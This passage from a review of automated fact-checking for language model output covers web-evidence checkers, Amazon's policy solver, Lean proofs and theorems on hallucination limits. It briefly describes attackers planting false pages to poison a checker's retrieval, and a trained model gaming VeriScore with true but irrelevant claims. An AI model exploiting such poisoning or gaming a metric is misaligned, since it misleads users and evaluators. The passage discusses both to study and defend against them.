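VeriScore has no relevance check, so a model could score well with true but irrelevant claims. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote about garden designers in general, and VeriScore counted the claims as supported. Removing claims that an automatic check judged irrelevant lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points. But only about 55% of the removed claims were actually irrelevant, which fits Song and colleagues' criticism of SAFE.

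Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, made a similar comparison with answers to 200 history questions from the internet forum Reddit. Each answer had about 22 claims, and the researchers retrieved three Wikipedia results or five Google results per claim. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average counts were:

| Evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
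| Wikipedia | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Google Search | 15 | 2 | 5 |

Google Search settled more than half of the undecided claims, mostly as supported. Nobody had labeled these answers by hand, so the counts don't show how many of the additional verdicts were right. The results also depended on the judge's prompt. With FActScore's two-label prompt, Llama 3.1 70B found 15 claims supported by Wikipedia and 18 by Google. With prompts that allowed "undecided", it found only 5 to 8 supported by Wikipedia and 15 or 16 by Google.

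*LLMpedia* found the opposite effect for the subjects of the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims about them, and a set of 133 vetted websites supported 76.3%. Each source contradicted less than 1%. This is probably because *LLMpedia* searched the vetted sites only for the subject's name and read at most three pages, while VeriScore searches separately for every claim. Wikipedia also covers these subjects in unusual detail. Web evidence therefore supports more claims than Wikipedia only if the search is thorough enough, and its advantage is probably largest where the Wikipedia article is short.

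### False claims with support on the web

Suppose the websites that give Holm a medal all copied one mistaken page. A checker that counts them as independent sources will become more confident with each copy. FactReasoner, which combines passages into a probability, shows how much. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that a claim is true and 0.99 that a retrieved passage is true. If a relation model puts the probability that each page entails the claim at 0.8, then with n pages:

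P(claim is true) = 0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 0.206ⁿ)

The number 0.206 is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8. One page gives a probability of 0.80, and three independent pages give 0.98. If two of the three are copies of the other, the probability stays at 0.80 because the copies add no evidence.

Marinescu and colleagues note that users can give less reliable sources a lower starting probability. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.99, 0.206 becomes 0.5, and the three pages give 0.80. But the local newspaper that reported Holm's job at Lyse Paints might get the same low rating, and its single report would then give only 0.62. The false medal would still look more credible than the true job. To avoid this, a checker would have to detect copying as well as rate sources.

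Machine-written pages add to the problem. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of AI-generated pages among the sources that generative search engines cite, reports NewsGuard's count of 2,089 undisclosed AI-generated news sites. *LLMpedia* examined Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, and found that Wikipedia contradicted 1.8% of its claims and was not enough to settle another 19.1%. Grokipedia's wording is also close to Wikipedia's, which suggests that it reuses Wikipedia's text. A checker that found a claim in both might count one source twice.

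Rewriting a true page can also make it a worse source for answering questions. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025), models answered questions using news articles that another model had revised. The accuracy of their answers barely changed when ChatGPT had revised the articles but dropped clearly when Gemini had.

Someone may also plant false pages, which can raise the false acceptance rate the same way copied errors do, by making up more of what the checker reads. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends consulting several sources and existing fact-checks. It cites a method that can protect a system as long as the attacker controls only some of the retrieved passages. Fact-checks help with well-known falsehoods, but probably nobody has written one about Holm's medal.

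A stricter remedy is to search only trusted sites. In medicine, this may exclude little useful evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a web search when the supplied text is insufficient, which raised F1 on a biomedical test from 62.0% to 66.7%. Most of the helpful evidence came from authoritative sources such as PubMed. The restriction excludes more for obscure subjects. *LLMpedia* found no usable page on its vetted sites for 28% of the subjects that Wikipedia lacks. A list of trusted sites would exclude the websites that mention Holm's medal, but it would probably exclude the local newspaper too.

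### The "not enough evidence" verdict

Models use the verdict "not enough evidence" too rarely in some situations and too often in others.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested model judges on 300 claims, giving them only evidence that belonged to other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, and 63% of those verdicts matched the correct label. A 27-billion-parameter model gave a definite verdict on 21, and 81% of those matched. The models were probably relying on memory. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also finds that model judges underuse the verdicts "not enough information" and "conflicting". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that no system scored above 0.1 on these two classes in a recent competition on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with web evidence.

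More text can make the problem worse. The same study first gave its checker small collections built from the annotators' evidence, with about 50 passages for each set of Wikipedia claims. When it gave the checker all of Wikipedia instead, or a large web archive for the AVeriTeC claims, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the loss was in those whose correct answer was "not enough information". The likely reason, as with fact-check databases, is that a large corpus nearly always contains something related to the claim.

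With the small collections, the checker also made the opposite error, answering "not enough information" for 33 claims although the judge had all the evidence needed to settle them. The judge abstained on 15 of these. On the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but a program overruled it because the reply broke a rule, such as the requirement to identify a passage that supports the verdict. On AVeriTeC, these rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65%, while always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%.

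"Refuted" verdicts need checking too. *LLMpedia* had a person review 99 of its judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind. The reviewer considered 24 of the 99 claims refuted, and so disagreed with at least nine of the judge's 33 refutations.

A test of the "not enough evidence" verdict must also include near misses, such as a page that gives Holm's employers but not the years she worked for them. A test with only missing or off-topic evidence leaves these hard cases out. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that what we can conclude a checker has learned depends on how the test's examples of insufficient evidence were built.

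### Changing search results and archived evidence

A live search can return different pages for the same claim. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, notes that results vary with time, location and search provider. A checker may therefore accept Holm's job at Lyse Paints on Monday and reject it on Friday because the newspaper has dropped out of the top ten results. For a fair comparison, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires all models to use the same search engine, but that engine's results can still change.

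*SciHazard* (2026) solves this by storing every search response with its query, settings and date limit. Later runs use the same evidence without searching again. However, the archive will go out of date, and it preserves false pages along with true ones.

Archives can also have large gaps. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* used 99 AVeriTeC claims for which annotators had cited web pages. The archived collections contained every cited page for 39 claims, some for 27, and none for 33.

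A checker can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. In the same study, 20 of 293 verdicts changed when identical requests were sent to the same model twice, with settings meant to remove randomness. Claim extraction also varies. Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half. A developer who wants to reproduce a score should therefore store the extracted claims and verdicts along with the search results. The stored pages also help explain mistakes. If a checker accepted the claim about Holm's medal, a reader could open the pages it used and see that they were copied from one another.

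## Checking by derivation: rulebooks and formal proofs

An employee who asks a company chatbot about parental leave wants an answer about her own case. No list or web page contains that answer, but the company's leave policy may determine it. If it does, a checker can test whether the chatbot's answer follows from the policy's rules, just as the hospital's checker had to derive that an overdose of remedy K damages the liver.

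Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers such a checker, called Automated Reasoning checks. Mathematicians similarly use programs such as Lean to confirm new theorems. In both cases, the guarantee covers only a formal version of the claim, so someone still has to check that this version means the same as the original.

### From a policy document to a verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how Amazon's system works. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted a version of the paper in November 2025. The steps are:

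1. A language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each one into variables and logical rules. The system merges variables that mean the same thing and combines the rules into one policy model.
2. People who know the policy can inspect the rules, try them on sample questions and correct them. This step is optional.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises, which are the stated facts of the case, and a conclusion.
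4. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, compares the translations. By default, all three must agree.
5. The solver tests the conclusion against the rules and the premises.

In the last step, the solver looks for a scenario in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If there is none, the conclusion follows from the policy. It also looks for a scenario in which they hold and the conclusion is true. With M for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, the verdicts in the paper and in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* are:

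| Verdict | Condition | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C | Show the answer |
| Invalid | M and P entail not-C | Block or rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor not-C | Add the missing conditions, ask the user, or show the answer with a caveat |
| Impossible | M entails not-P | Look for a contradiction in the question or the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Describe the variables better, or ask the user |
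| No translations | Some or all of the text does not fit the policy's variables | Add variables, or filter out off-topic questions |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the system's limits | Shorten the text or simplify the policy |

"Satisfiable" is the open-world "unknown", since the conclusion holds in some scenarios the policy allows and fails in others.

The system tests for "impossible" before "invalid" and "valid". Contradictory premises entail every statement, so without this test an answer to an impossible question would qualify as both "invalid" and "valid".

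### Leave after 18 months and after three

AWS's documentation uses this rule as an example:

If an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible for parental leave.

The table applies it to five exchanges. The last column applies Reiter's closed-world rule.

| The employee states | The chatbot answers | Verdict | Closed-world reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | You are eligible | Valid | true |
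| Full-time, 18 months | You are not eligible | Invalid | false |
| Full-time, 3 months | You are eligible | Satisfiable | false |
| Full-time, 3 months | You are not eligible | Satisfiable | true |
| 18 months, hours not mentioned | You are eligible | Satisfiable | false |

The rule describes one way to qualify and does not exclude others. Suppose another part of the handbook grants leave to staff who transferred from a sister company, and the translation omits it. A transferred employee with three months' service would be eligible, but the closed-world checker would reject the correct answer in the third row and approve the wrong one in the fourth. In the last row, it would treat the employee as part-time because she didn't mention her hours.

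The closed-world reading in effect changes "if" to "if and only if", as Clark's completion does. That is right if the handbook lists every way to qualify, but the policy's author should then add a second rule stating that an employee who is not full-time, or who has worked for 12 months or less, is not eligible. With that rule, the solver returns "invalid" for the third row and "valid" for the fourth.

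People can easily assume the second rule without noticing. In their instructions to language model judges, An and colleagues give an example in which a policy grants parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, and an answer promises leave after three months. They classify the answer as invalid, although the policy sentence, taken literally, neither confirms nor contradicts it.

Searching for scenarios can also reveal possibilities that a language model misses. In another example from the paper, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, admission costs $35.75. Two Claude models from 2025 approved the answer based on this calculation. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents each that count as a dollar toward admission, although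 using them caps the discount at 25%. If she buys 15 credits, the total falls to $35.34, which she can afford.

The solver found this scenario and returned "satisfiable". Most people would call the chatbot's answer false because the visitor can get in by buying credits. The translation treated the number of credits as an unknown fact about her, although she can choose it. The verdict was still enough to stop the chatbot from turning her away.

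### Amazon's accuracy figures

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-answer pairs based on 59 policy documents. Of the answers, 377 were correct. Most of the other 186 were made by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. The system built its rules automatically, and nobody corrected them. It checked each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

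The researchers define soundness as:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language model judges agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
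| One judge with extended reasoning | 622 (55.0%) | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 75 (6.6%) | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

In logic, a sound system never proves anything false from true premises. Amazon measures soundness differently, and a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention and report it with recall, the share of correct answers approved. They argue that a company with thousands of chats a day cares most about how often a customer gets a wrong answer marked as valid.

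Most of the system's advantage over the judges comes from approving fewer answers. If the judge with extended reasoning discarded 73% of its approvals at random, it would approve about 166 correct answers and 13 others, for a soundness of 99.2%, above Amazon's 99% target. The difference between the system's 10 wrong approvals and the judge's 13 is too small to mean much, especially since the decisions repeat the same 563 items. So the test gives little evidence that an approval from the solver is more reliable than one from a judge, at least when the rules are uncorrected. However, the solver identifies the rules behind each approval, which lets an auditor check them.

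The benchmark contains more wrong answers than a good chatbot would produce. If 90% of a chatbot's answers were correct and the checker's error rates stayed the same, 98.7% of the approved answers would be correct, but so would about 89% of the answers that were not approved. An and colleagues therefore treat a missing approval as a reason to revise the answer or call in a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision by a language model raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. Amazon's own checker judged which answers were valid, so the increase doesn't show how many of the revised answers were right.

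### Errors the solver cannot detect

According to AWS's documentation, the solver's reasoning is mathematically sound, but the translation uses language models and may contain errors. A wrong approval can also come from the policy or the facts. In each row below, the solver works correctly and returns "valid", although the right verdict under the one-rule leave policy is "satisfiable".

| Source of the error | Example |
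|---|---|
| Translation of the policy | The rule omits "full-time", and the system approves leave for a part-time employee with 18 months' service |
| Translation of the exchange | A full-time employee writes "18 weeks", and the premise becomes 18 months |
| The policy document | The company requires 24 months, but the handbook has a misprint and gives 12 |
| An outdated policy model | The company raises the requirement to 24 months, but the checker still uses the old rule |
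| The stated facts | A part-time employee tells the chatbot that she works full-time |

Requiring three translations to agree catches mistakes that only one model makes, but not a misreading that all three share or an error in the rules. All ten wrong approvals in the first row of Amazon's results came after three translations had agreed.

To help people find errors in the rules, AWS provides a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from. A case study by An and colleagues of Ryanair's refund policy shows what such a review can find. One sentence in the policy denies a refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a later one makes an exception for passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both into rules without exceptions. The rules therefore contradicted each other when a passenger denied boarding asked about a refund,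 and the result was "impossible". Other problems were in the policy itself, which does not make clear whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can also claim a refund.

Correcting the rules took several hours. Approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and approvals of wrong answers fell from two to zero out of 18. With so few tests, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 18%. The people correcting the rules could also see about two-thirds of the tests.

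The solver also ignores anything it has no variable for. AWS gives the example of a student who writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be "valid". The system lists the untranslated part separately, so a developer who looks only at the verdict will miss it.

Outdated rules are easy to overlook because a deployed checker can use a fixed, numbered version of the policy. This gives auditors a stable record, but when the company changes its leave policy, the checker will apply the old one until somebody deploys a new version. A package filter with an old snapshot has the same problem.

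Researchers are also trying to check translations. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a method that derives the possible logical readings of a sentence and certifies a language model's translation if it is equivalent to at least one of them. If the check is inconclusive, the method abstains. Its guarantee assumes that every reading it derives is an acceptable interpretation of the sentence. Even then, the certified reading may not be the one the writer intended, which matters for sentences like Ryanair's.

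*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, argues that a system keeps its guarantee when a language model translates the input, as long as a sound program such as Lean or an SMT solver makes the final decision. If a second language model decides instead, the guarantee becomes only probabilistic. This argument holds for the formal statement, but the guarantee for the sentence the employee reads is conditional in both cases because it also depends on a language model's translation.

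### Closed shapes for data graphs

Rules can also be closed. SHACL is a language from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for validating data graphs, which store facts as subject–relation–object statements, as Wikidata does. A "shape" sets conditions for a kind of entry, such as a person. Normally, a shape constrains only the properties it lists. If its author marks it as closed, the validator also reports any unlisted property in an entry as a violation.

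In W3C's example, a closed shape for people lists a first name and a last name. Bob's entry has a first name and a middle initial, so the validator flags the initial. Alice's entry has only a first name and passes, because closing a shape forbids unlisted properties but does not require the listed ones.

The report on Bob means that his entry does not fit the form, but he may well have that middle initial. For an unlisted property, Amazon's system would instead report that it could not translate that part of the text. A closed shape is useful where unexpected data would cause trouble, such as in a program that reads only two name fields, but a failed check should not count as evidence that a statement is false.

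SHACL can also restrict a property to a list of permitted values. Matching is exact, so the number 4 stored as one data type does not match "04" stored as another.

Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole* tested what ordinary, open shapes miss. Fabio Rovai used three public vocabularies to create 300 data graphs, each with one or two invented terms, such as "priceBracket" in place of the real "priceRange". Ordinary shapes accepted all 300. A separate check that each term exists in its vocabulary flagged all 300 and none of 300 clean graphs. As with PackMonitor's zeros, these results follow almost entirely from the design, because no shape mentioned the invented terms and the vocabulary check used the same lists that Rovai had used to confirm the terms were invented.

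Closing the shapes would have caught the invented properties. But Rovai objects that closed shapes require an author to list every permitted property in every shape, do not check whether a class name exists, and reject legitimate terms from other vocabularies. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a draft from August, would reduce the first problem, because a new option collects the permitted properties automatically from an entry's classes and their parent classes.

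### Proofs of new theorems

A proof checker works from axioms and definitions, just as Amazon's solver works from a policy. In Lean, the user writes a theorem as a formal statement and adds a proof. A small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and shows that their sum is 2(m + n). This short proof covers infinitely many sums, which no list could contain.

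In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on October 26. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day.

A closed-world checker with a list of known theorems would have marked the conjecture false on October 17, because nobody had proved it. An open-world search would have returned "unknown". Neither could have approved the proof a day later, but Lean could, because it needs only the axioms and the proof's steps, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote the steps.

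The same announcement shows that an allowlist can also be too permissive. OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and Lean confirmed this proof as well. Researchers had widely believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers relied on it, so an allowlist of generally accepted statements in computer science might easily have included it.

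When Lean rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, since the rejection shows only that this proof has an error or a gap. Lean can establish that a statement is false only by checking a proof of its negation, so in this respect it works like an open-world checker.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, the statement would be trivial to prove, because any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would accept the proof, even though it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

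*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) raised this issue about an earlier release, OpenAI's October 6 results on 372 open problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues".

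The formal statement can also be narrower than the paper it accompanies. In December, OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

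Checking a formal statement is usually much easier than checking a proof. A mathematician has to read only the statement and its definitions, which may take up a page or two, and can skip the hundreds of pages of steps that Lean has verified. Each theorem needs only one such review. A company that uses Amazon's system can review its rules once, but every new question and answer needs a new translation, and nobody has time to review every translation.

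### Claims that no rule implies

Derivation works for theorems because a theorem is by definition a consequence of the axioms. It works for leave policies because a company creates the right to time off by adopting the rule, much as a regulator creates a license by recording it. Some rules are still hard to apply. If a policy requires "reasonable notice", a solver can't determine whether nine days is enough unless someone first defines it as a number of days.

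Most facts about the world do not follow from any rules we could write down. No set of axioms implies that paracetamol can cause serious skin reactions, or that the invented chemist Ada Holm worked for Lyse Paints. Doctors had to observe the reactions, and somebody had to record where Holm worked.

People can use a derivation to work out things they haven't observed. Astronomers calculate the date of a future eclipse from the laws of motion and the measured positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun. A program could check every step of the calculation, but the date would still be wrong if a measurement were wrong. Similarly, in the parental leave example, the solver can prove that a full-time employee with 18 months of service is eligible under the rule, but the checker has to look in the company's payroll records to find out whether this employee works full-time.

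## What can be proved about a checker

A derivation from a leave policy or a proof in Lean settles one claim at a time. Theorists have also asked what a checker can guarantee about everything a model might state. Their theorems describe simplified worlds in which every statement is either true or false, so how far the theorems apply to a real checker depends on their assumptions.

### Answering only from a database

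*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) observes that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. The system can use a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and say "I don't know" to everything else. This works if the database entries are correct, the system matches questions exactly, and "I don't know" doesn't count as an error.

The system declines questions its database doesn't cover, even when a language model would answer them correctly. Suppose people ask it 1,000 questions and the database covers 600. It answers those 600 correctly and declines the other 400. If a language model would get 70% of those 400 right, declining avoids 120 wrong answers but loses 280 right ones.

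Whether that is a good trade depends on the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. Attempting the 400 questions would add 160 points at t = 0.5, where an error loses one point, but subtract 800 at t = 0.9, where an error loses nine. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined give no credit for abstaining, so the guessing model always does at least as well on those tests.

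There is also a cost in calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the errors of a base model, which is a model trained only to imitate its training text:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often a classifier based on the model's probabilities would mislabel statements drawn from an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to a set of statements with their total probability in the training text. The set contains every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|.

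Birthdays show how errors and miscalibration trade off. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Suppose the training text always states a date, and the system knows the birthdays in 60% of questions:

| Response to the other 40% | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Guess each of the 365 days with equal probability | 39.9% | 0 |
| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 40% |

The database system's δ equals the share of questions it declines to answer. It avoids errors by departing from its training text, in which questions are always answered with a date.

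For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers also tie the error rate to the share of training facts that occur only once. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of such facts. The exact theorem gives a weaker bound for small training sets. In this example, it guarantees that a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. A database avoids this problem because it needs only one entry for each fact.

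### Are errors inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that for every computable language model, there is a possible world in which the model answers infinitely many questions wrongly.

The proof is a diagonal argument. We number all the models in a set and all possible questions, then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model then makes at least one error. If we instead define the right answer to question i to differ from the answers of models 1 through i, every model makes infinitely many errors.

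The proof constructs this truth only to make the models wrong. The theorem therefore shows that no model is right in every possible world, but not that any model errs often in ours. Ziwei Xu and colleagues also state that the result does not cover models that draw on external knowledge, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their theorem is thus compatible with Kalai's database.

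In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied that an infinite set of errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose people ask question i with probability 1/2ⁱ, and a model answers the first twenty questions correctly and all the others incorrectly. It errs on infinitely many questions, but users see an error only about once in a million questions asked.

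Suzuki and colleagues proved that, whatever the truth is, a suitable training method can make the probability of error as low as desired, given enough training examples that are all correct and drawn from the same distribution as the later questions. The number needed can depend on that distribution.

Their proof uses a lookup table that stores question-answer pairs and returns an empty string for everything else. This is almost the same as Kalai's database, except that an empty string normally counts as an error here. The table must therefore contain nearly all the questions people ask, weighted by how often they ask them.

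This can take an enormous amount of data, because the number of examples in the proof grows with the number of possible strings, and 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use, but they show that without assumptions about the structure of language, no other method needs much less data in the worst case. For a fixed list, the theorem is reassuring only where people keep asking the same few questions.

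Bowen Xu disagrees with both groups. He uses "closed world" to mean that training data match later use. He objects to the diagonal argument because real inputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and because its formal definition counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Against Suzuki and colleagues, he argues that nothing guarantees that future questions will resemble past ones.

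### Learning from true examples alone

These results concern systems that answer questions. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied detectors. They describe a game between a detector and an adversary:

1. The adversary chooses K, the set of all true statements, from a known collection of candidate sets called languages. It also chooses G, the set of statements that a model can produce.
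2. At each step, the adversary shows the detector one statement from K. Every true statement must appear eventually, but the order is arbitrary and repeats are allowed.
3. The detector may ask finitely many questions about whether a statement belongs to G or to one of the candidate languages.
4. The detector then announces whether G contains anything false.

The detector succeeds "in the limit" if its verdicts are all correct from some step onward. It doesn't have to identify that step.

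Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector exists for a collection exactly when a learner can identify K in the limit from the same examples, a problem that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. If a learner can identify K, a detector can compare the model's statements with the learner's current guess. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to find K by treating each candidate language as a model's output. The learner drops any candidate that lacks an observed example or that the detector flags as containing falsehoods. The first remaining candidate is eventually K.

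One of their examples uses numbers as statements. Each candidate language contains the multiples of one number, and K is the even numbers. A detector can guess K from the greatest common divisor of the examples so far:

| Examples so far | Guess for K | Verdict if G is the multiples of 4 | Verdict if G is the multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | multiples of 12 | hallucinates (wrong) | hallucinates |
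| 12, 18 | multiples of 6 | hallucinates (wrong) | hallucinates |
| 12, 18, 4 | even numbers | does not hallucinate | hallucinates |

From the third example on, both verdicts stay correct. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this collection as having no detector. A detector exists because the smallest number in K must eventually appear, and from then on the common divisor gives the right language. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

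Detection does fail for another simple collection. Suppose there are infinitely many numbered statements, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. The model produces all of them. The adversary shows statements 2, 3, 4 and so on but holds back statement 1. If statement 1 were false, the detector would only ever see these statements, so it must eventually announce a hallucination. The adversary then reveals statement 1 and holds back another statement that has not yet appeared, until the detector announces a hallucination again. By repeating this, the adversary eventually shows every statement, so all of them are true, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

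An allowlist contains only true examples, so it gives a detector the same kind of information as this game. If the list is correct, a closed-world checker never accepts a false statement. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which also requires the right verdict on a truthful model. The checker doesn't meet that requirement, because its list is finite at every step and it therefore rejects infinitely many of the model's true statements.

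But if the operator knows that the list is complete, as with a current package registry, any claim without an entry on the list is known to be false.

The impossibility also depends on a single verdict covering infinitely many statements. Checking one claim against a list that keeps growing eventually gives the right answer, because the claim will appear on the list at some point if and only if it is true. But the wait can be arbitrarily long, and a fixed snapshot of the list may omit a true claim.

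### Adding labeled falsehoods

Karbasi and colleagues also studied a game in which the adversary shows every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. In this game, a detector exists for every countable collection. It announces a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labeled false that the model can produce. It never does this for a truthful model, and it eventually does for any other model because every false statement eventually appears with its label.

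This detector is a blocklist. Like the two-outcome "open-world" verifier that Liu, Rao and colleagues describe, it accepts every statement until somebody labels it false. The theorem requires a label for every statement, but a real fact-check database contains only the falsehoods that somebody decided to investigate. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled falsehoods a detector needs in practice and what happens when some labels are wrong.

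### Covering every true statement

A similar trade-off limits models designed to avoid falsehoods as they generate text. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) considers a generator that learns from random true statements. The generator is consistent if, as its training data grow, the probability that it can produce anything false or already in that data falls to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every true statement outside that data rises to one.

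Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no generator from a broad class that includes next-word predictors can have both properties when a learner cannot identify K in the limit, which is the case for most collections of languages. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that consistency alone is always possible. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that only writes "I am a language model", which is always true but almost never useful.

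The numbered statements show why the two goals conflict. Compare two rules for what the generator may produce:

| Rule | If one statement is false | If all statements are true |
|---|---|---|
| Produce any unseen statement | Can always produce the false one | Covers everything |
| Hold back the lowest-numbered unseen statement | Eventually holds back only the false one | Always holds back a true one |

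The generator can't determine whether a statement is missing because it is false or because it has not come up yet. Labeled falsehoods solve this, since the generator can then withhold only the statements marked false. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with such examples, both properties are possible for every countable collection.

A system restricted to a list, such as PackMonitor's mask on install commands, is safe but excludes every valid item outside the list. An open system that tries to cover all truths needs negative information or must risk some errors. But the breadth requirement is so strict that the cautious rule in the table fails it by omitting one true statement out of infinitely many, which no user would notice. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a generator must lose much coverage to avoid errors.

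### Keeping only high-scoring claims

A developer may accept a small, known risk of error instead of demanding certainty. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims from an answer so that, with a chosen probability of at least 1−α, everything left is true. Their method, conformal factuality, needs a score for each claim and a set of calibration answers whose claims people have labeled true or false. In the version that keeps claims scoring above a threshold, it works as follows:

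1. For each calibration answer, find the highest score of any false claim. A threshold at or above this score would have removed every falsehood. If the answer has no false claims, record a number below every possible score, such as −1 if scores run from 0 to 1.
2. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest.
3. Use the number in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
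4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest number. Suppose it is 0.82, and the hospital's chatbot makes four claims about paracetamol:

| Claim | In fact | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reduces fever | true | 0.97 | kept |
| An overdose damages the liver | true | 0.91 | kept |
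| It can cause serious skin reactions | true | 0.74 | removed |
| It cures malaria | false | 0.35 | removed |

The guarantee follows from counting. The new answer also has a highest false score, here 0.35. Adding it to the 99 calibration numbers makes 100, and it is equally likely to have any rank among them. In 90 of the 100 ranks it is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim at least 90% of the time.

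The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 answers is equally likely. This holds if all of them are random draws from the same stream of questions, answered by the same model and scored in the same way. Even random scores would satisfy the theorem, but the threshold would then be so high that few true claims would pass. The size of the calibration set also limits how small α can be. With 99 answers, α can't go below 1%, because at 1% the threshold is already the largest of the 99 numbers.

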